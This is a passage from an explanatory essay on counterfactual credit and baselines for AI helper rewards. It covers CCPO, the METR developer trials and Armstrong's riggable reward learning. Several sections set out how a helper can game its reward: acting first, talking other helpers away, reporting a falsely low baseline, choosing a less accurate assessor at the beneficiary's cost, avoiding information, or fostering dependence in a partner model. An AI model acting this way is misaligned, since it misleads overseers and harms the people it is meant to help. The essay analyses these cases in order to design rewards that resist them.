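A designer might instead measure Ana's welfare just before each helper acts and credit that helper with the increase. The helper then earns 4 if it arrives before Ben and 1 if it arrives after him. It would give up as much as 3 points to get there first, although Ana's welfare ends at 9 either way. If hurrying reduces its reward by 2, the helper earns 2 by hurrying and 1 by letting Ben go first, so it learns to hurry.

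When a job needs every helper, the same rule rewards the last to act. Sempere imagines Alice waiting until Bob has given his $1,000 to project P, so that she can claim all 15 units of good for completing it. If Bob also waits for Alice, P never gets any money. If a government builds clinics that few people use and a charity then sends reminders, the charity seems to deserve all the credit for the extra vaccinations. If the charity was ready first and had to wait for the clinics, the government seems to deserve it.

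Shapley values remove both incentives because they average over all possible orders of the helpers. A difference reward that the designer calculates after everyone has finished also removes them, because the helper's credit is then 1 whether it arrived before or after Ben. If Ana suffers while she waits, faster help is worth more, and the designer should include that in W instead of rewarding whoever arrives first.

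### Driving others away

A helper can also raise its score by keeping other helpers away, for example by talking Ben out of visiting. Ana still reaches 9, but the helper's credit rises from 1 to 4 if the designer calculates the baseline from a point after Ben has decided not to come. The credit stays at 1 if the baseline branches from the start, before the helper spoke to Ben.

Ana seems to lose nothing, but only because the helper never fails. Suppose it breaks down one day in ten, and Ben fills in on those days if he is still available:

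| | Ben stays available | The helper sends Ben away |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's expected welfare | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Credit, baseline calculated afterwards | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Credit, baseline branching from the start | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Shapley credit, calculated afterwards | 2.25 | 3.6 |
| Shapley credit, branching from the start | 2.25 | 2.1 |

Ana loses 0.3 points on average when the helper sends Ben away. A baseline that branches from the start lowers the helper's reward by the same 0.3 points, while one calculated after Ben has gone raises it by 2.7. Shapley credits reduce this gain to 1.35 points but don't remove it, because Ben stops counting as a helper once he is gone. For this problem, the point from which the designer calculates the baseline matters more than the choice between differences and shares.

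Shapley values can reward a helper for pushing aside someone better. The discussion under *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* includes a bystander who shoves paramedics out of the way to perform CPR and injures the patient's spine. Suppose the patient's welfare would be 0 with no help, 10 with the paramedics alone and 6 with the bystander, who keeps the paramedics away. The bystander adds 6 if they join first and −4 if they join second, so their Shapley credit is the average, 1. A replacement baseline correctly gives −4. A baseline that freezes the paramedics where they stood after the shove gives 6, which is the worst of the three results because it rewards the bystander most.

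Branching from the start works only if the designer also updates the baseline for events the helper didn't cause. If Ben moves to another city for a job, Ana would be at 5 without the helper, so the helper's credit should rise to 4. A designer who kept the baseline at 8 might send the helper to someone else and leave Ana with nobody. Whether or not the helper was the cause, the designer sees only that Ben has stopped coming, and needs to find out whether he would have stopped if the helper had never spoken to him.

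## Whether the no-help outcome can be estimated

A designer who has chosen the right baseline may still be unable to find its value. If Ben has stopped visiting, nobody can observe whether he would have come if there had never been a helper. The designer can estimate the missing outcome by withholding help from some people at random, by rerunning the task in a simulator without the helper, or by predicting it from a causal model, but these methods don't all estimate the same baseline.

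### Which baseline each method gives

When a designer withholds the helper from some people, they can still find help elsewhere, as many Head Start families did, so their average welfare is a replacement baseline. The baseline also depends on when the designer draws lots. If the designer draws them before anyone meets the helper and never sends it to those who lose, the comparison is with initial inaction. If the designer draws lots every morning and keeps the helper away on some days, everyone has already had its earlier help, so the comparison is stepwise. Once the helper had been doing Omar's accounts, the first trial would put his unaided welfare at 6 and the daily one at 2, each correct for its own baseline.

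A simulator can give the frozen or the replacement baseline, but the replacement baseline is accurate only if the simulated Ben reacts as the real one would.

A causal model is a set of equations that describe how actions and circumstances produce outcomes. It can supply any of the baselines, even for a single person, because the designer can set the helper's action to "nothing" and choose what else may change. But several sets of equations often fit the same data equally well and give different answers.

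### What a trial can identify

A randomized trial observes each person either with help or without it. Because chance decides who gets help, comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the average signed difference:

average of (W − b) = average W with help − average W without help

The average clipped benefit can't be estimated this way. The average of max(0, W − b) depends on how outcomes with and without help are paired within each person. A trial can't measure this joint distribution, because nobody both receives the help and goes without it.

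Suppose 80% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated patients do. Let x be the number in every 100 who would recover only if treated. The totals then fix the other three groups:

| | Would recover untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers if treated | 80 − x | x |
| Dies if treated | x − 30 | 50 − x |

No group can have fewer than zero people, so x lies between 30 and 50. The treatment may therefore kill nobody who would have recovered untreated, or it may kill as many as 20 in 100. The two treatments in *Counterfactual harm* have an x of 30 and 40, and a trial would find the same recovery rate for both. A larger trial would measure the 80% and the 50% more precisely, but it would not narrow the range between 30 and 50. In general, if p₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it,

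max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Credit for an individual case is just as uncertain. The probability of necessity is the chance that a patient who recovered after treatment would have died without it. Here it is x/80, so it could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

Finding something that predicts the untreated outcome is better than assuming that the treatment never kills anyone. That assumption makes x exactly 30, but it rules out the losses that clipping hides. A blood test, for example, might show which half of the patients would recover untreated. If the trial finds that all of them also recover when treated, the treatment kills none of them and x is 30. If only 60% of them recover when treated, the treatment kills 20 in every 100 patients and x is 50.

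A designer who has only trial data should use the signed difference between the treated and untreated averages. Subtracting the untreated average from each patient's result and then clipping negative scores to 0 gives the wrong answer. Suppose recovery is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the untreated average is 0.5. If 80% of treated patients recover, each survivor scores 0.5 and each death scores 0, so the average is 0.4, regardless of how many of the deaths the treatment caused. Without clipping, each death scores −0.5 and the average is 0.3, which is the correct signed difference.

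### Rerunning a partner alone

The missing outcome is easier to obtain when the beneficiary is software, because the designer can run it again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, or CCPO, does this with pairs of language models that solve mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning. The other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers each problem from the question alone, and the Thinker's raw credit is

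score of the pair − score of the Solver alone

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets 1 when the pair was right but the Solver alone was wrong, −1 when the reverse was true, and 0 when its reasoning made no difference. The Solver's solo result is a replacement baseline, because the Solver works the problem out itself when the Thinker is absent. The Solver can't have the same kind of baseline, since removing it would leave no answer, so the Solver's reward combines the pair's result with its own solo result.

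The method requires the solo run to be independent of what the Thinker has just written. Subtracting the solo score then doesn't change the average direction of the learning updates, because the score doesn't depend on the Thinker's choice of words. If the two runs shared a memory, the Thinker could earn credit by leaving something there that made the solo answer worse. Independence doesn't guarantee faster learning, because the subtraction reduces noise only if the solo score is closer to the best possible baseline than zero is.

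The researchers trained four pairs with one learning algorithm and compared CCPO with a reward that both models shared. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of the five tests:

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
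| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons across all five tests. With a second learning algorithm and two models, it did better in four comparisons, worse in three and equally well in three. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation, so the evidence that it trains better pairs is weak.

The researchers also removed the Thinker from three of the trained pairs. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Solvers performed nearly as well alone.

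The independence condition applies to each run separately, but over the course of training, the Thinker's reasoning affects what the Solver learns. A Solver that always has this reasoning available might get worse at working alone, which would create a manufactured need for the Thinker and raise its credit. Rewarding the Solver partly for its solo result should reduce this risk, but the experiments did not test for it.

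### Unaided performance changes

An estimate of the no-help outcome can go out of date even if the helper does nothing to change it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate. In the first round, people working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool, who by then had more practice, were right 82.7% of the time. A designer who kept using the first figure would have credited an assistant that made no difference with an improvement of 7.6 percentage points.

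The value of the help also changed. The researchers gave human raters the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident. In the second round, unaided raters judged 69.3% of these correctly, and raters who saw the search results and quotations the AI had found judged 73.3% correctly. By the third round, the same help made no significant difference. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than raters with no help. Jain and colleagues could detect this because they collected a new unaided baseline in each round. An assistant trained against a first-round baseline could have kept earning reward for advice that had begun to make raters less accurate.

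Software agents can also learn to do without help. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which each agent has several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Another agent can find out which one and post a warning, but it has to pay for the information and give up a chance of reward for itself. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to the model Muse Spark 1.1. The share of games in which every agent chose correctly rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the use of paid queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option was always the one that looked most valuable, so the agents could avoid it without any warning.

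In the original game, the no-help outcome had risen so high that warnings could add almost nothing. But when Malenfant made the unsafe option unrelated to apparent value, success without help fell to 12.5%, and when the unsafe option was always the one that looked least valuable, success fell to zero. A designer who had measured the no-help outcome in the original game would have concluded that warnings were worthless, even though they became essential once the game changed.

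Malenfant's own training method, CREDIT, compares complete runs with and without the query in matched games that look the same but have different unsafe options, so the agents can't rely on appearances. Agents trained this way kept using queries under all three arrangements, although the smaller models often failed to act on the warnings they received.

### When people refuse to go without

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by the research organisation METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they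 still believed it had made them 20% faster.

Asking people how they would have managed without help is the easiest way to estimate the baseline, but here the estimated effect of the help had the wrong sign. Suppose a task takes two hours without AI and therefore about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. A programmer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% would guess that the task would have taken nearly three hours alone. A reward based on that guess would credit the tool with saving 36 minutes, although it actually added 23 minutes.

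The trial's no-help condition excluded generative AI but allowed search engines, some of which use AI themselves. The trial also compared individual tasks rather than whole careers, so programmers who had already used AI brought any resulting habits or loss of skill into both conditions, as in a stepwise comparison.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but by then the no-AI condition was becoming hard to maintain. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that more programmers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed.

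The raw results were an 18% reduction in time for the ten returning programmers (95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and a 4% reduction for the newcomers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR called this an unreliable signal and thought the true benefit was probably larger. To see how a trial could understate the benefit, suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time for half of them by 60% and for the other half by 10%. The average saving is 35%, but if the programmer submits only the second half to the trial, the measured saving would be 10%. Random assignment can't correct for this because it only makes the comparison fair for tasks that are in the trial.

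METR considered assigning people, instead of individual tasks, to the AI or no-AI condition. Participants could then no longer pick the tasks they were willing to do without AI, but even more people might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition.

Another option is to infer the missing outcome from a model. In July, METR (2026) used the finding that the average code output of contributors at the AI company Anthropic had risen eightfold. This doesn't mean they had become eight times as productive, because people do more coding when it gets cheaper. METR related the quantities by

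M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

M is the increase in code output, g is how much AI speeds up coding, U is the overall gain in productivity, and σ measures how easily code can replace other work. Suppose coding used to take a third of the researchers' time. A standard economic model that fits this equation gives:

| σ | Speed-up in coding, g | Overall gain, U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 34 | about 1.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
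| 2 | 4 | 2 |

METR likewise found that its estimate of the overall gain hardly depended on σ. But the estimated speed-up in coding varies more than eightfold in the table, even though the data are the same. A designer would need to know σ to reward a coding assistant for the time it saves on code, but might not need it to reward the overall gain. In both cases, the designer would have to trust the rest of the model.

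### When the helper influences the estimate

A helper that supplies its own baseline has a reason to set it too low. Suppose Ana's welfare is 9 and would have been 8 without the helper. If the helper reports a baseline of 3, it earns 6 instead of 1. It could also lower the baseline without lying, by emphasizing her bad days in her medical notes or by leaving her badly prepared for a day when the designer tests how she copes alone.

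Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that can influence what they learn about their own reward. They call the learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change, on average, the reward function it ends up with. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. The child can earn 10 points if told to become a banker and 1 point if told to become a doctor. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child asks the mother even if doing so loses 1 point whichever career is right, because the remaining 9 points are still more than the 1 point from asking the father.

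A helper could make the same sacrifice at Ana's expense. Suppose it can choose who assesses how she would have managed alone. One assessor knows about Ben and will say 8. Another doesn't know about him and will say 5, but this second assessment tires Ana and lowers her welfare from 9 to 8. The helper gets a reward of 9 − 8 = 1 with the first assessor and 8 − 5 = 3 with the second, so it learns to choose the second, who is less accurate and leaves Ana worse off.

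The helper may also avoid learning what the no-help outcome would be. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. An agent that hadn't asked treated each career as equally likely, so it went for the banker's reward. It earned 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 on the correct reward. Similarly, if the designer assumes a baseline of 6 until someone asks Ben about his plans, the helper has a reason to make sure nobody asks.

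With the signed difference, it is enough that the helper can't change the estimate's average, because only the average affects its expected reward. With the clipped benefit, the helper must also be unable to make the estimate noisier. Suppose Ana's welfare is 6 and the estimate is also 6, so the helper gets no reward. If the helper can make the estimate come out at 4 or 8 with equal chance, the average is still 6, but the helper now gets a reward of 2 half the time.

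Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward by something the agent can't affect. If an agent is told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it has an incentive to write the message itself. That incentive disappears if the agent is told to maximize what someone would have written "if we had not turned you on", because its own message is no evidence of what that would have been. The corresponding baseline is initial inaction, in which the helper never acts, and the designer estimates it from evidence the helper can't alter, such as records from before it arrived.

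A helping reward could compare the agent's help with a default policy whose results are easy to predict, rather than with inaction, even if nobody would want the agent to follow that policy. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later earns reward for serving anyone who has one. The robot learns to give everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. The paper instead bases the reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. Checking everyone would be a poor policy to follow, since the robot loses a point for each check, but it makes a good default because its result depends only on the customer's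 age.

This removes the incentive to change the facts, but someone still has to calculate what the default would have led to. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate this with the agent's own model of the world, which they assume is accurate. If training rewarded that model for low baselines, it could become pessimistic about what happens without help. The designer should therefore train a separate estimator whose reward doesn't depend on the helper's success, and check it against cases where people went without help.

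Auditing the helper's own reports is less reliable. Suppose the designer withholds help in one case in ten, after the helper has reported a baseline, and deducts the square of the helper's average error. A helper that understates the baseline by e points gains 0.9e from the other cases and loses 0.1e² from the audits, so it does best by understating by 4.5 points. Making the penalty ten times as large still leaves an understatement of 0.45 points. The designer could instead ignore the helper's reports and estimate the baseline from the outcomes of the withheld cases.

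### The cost of withholding help

Checking the baseline this way means leaving some people without help that the designer believes is good for them. Suppose unaided welfare varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the helper adds 3 points on average. To estimate the average unaided welfare to within half a point, with 95% confidence, the designer has to leave about 62 people without help, who together lose about 186 points of welfare. Halving the margin of error quadruples both the number of people and the welfare lost. The designer also has to repeat the measurement if unaided performance changes.

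Whether it is worth withholding help to measure the baseline depends on how the designer will use the measurement. If the helper serves one person and can't refuse, it can learn well enough without a measured baseline, so there is little reason to withhold help to get one. There is more reason when nobody knows whether the help works. Before METR's first trial, almost everyone involved would have said that taking AI tools away from programmers would slow them down, but the trial found that they worked faster without the tools.

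If there isn't enough help for everyone, choosing who gets it by lottery does little extra harm, because some people would have gone without anyway. A designer can also delay help instead of denying it, or compare full help with a routine call. The call protects people from the worst outcomes, but the designer is then using a default-action baseline and still doesn't know the effect of having no help. When even a short delay could kill someone, such as a drowning person, randomly withholding help is indefensible, and the designer has to rely on past cases or a simulator.

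Asking for consent makes withholding help fairer but introduces a bias. The METR follow-up suggests that the people who expect to gain most from help are the least willing to risk going without it, so a trial of volunteers will tend to underestimate what the help is worth. Paying participants more may persuade some of them to join, but pressing them harder would defeat the purpose of asking for consent. As people come to rely on a kind of help, it therefore becomes harder to measure fairly how they would do without it.
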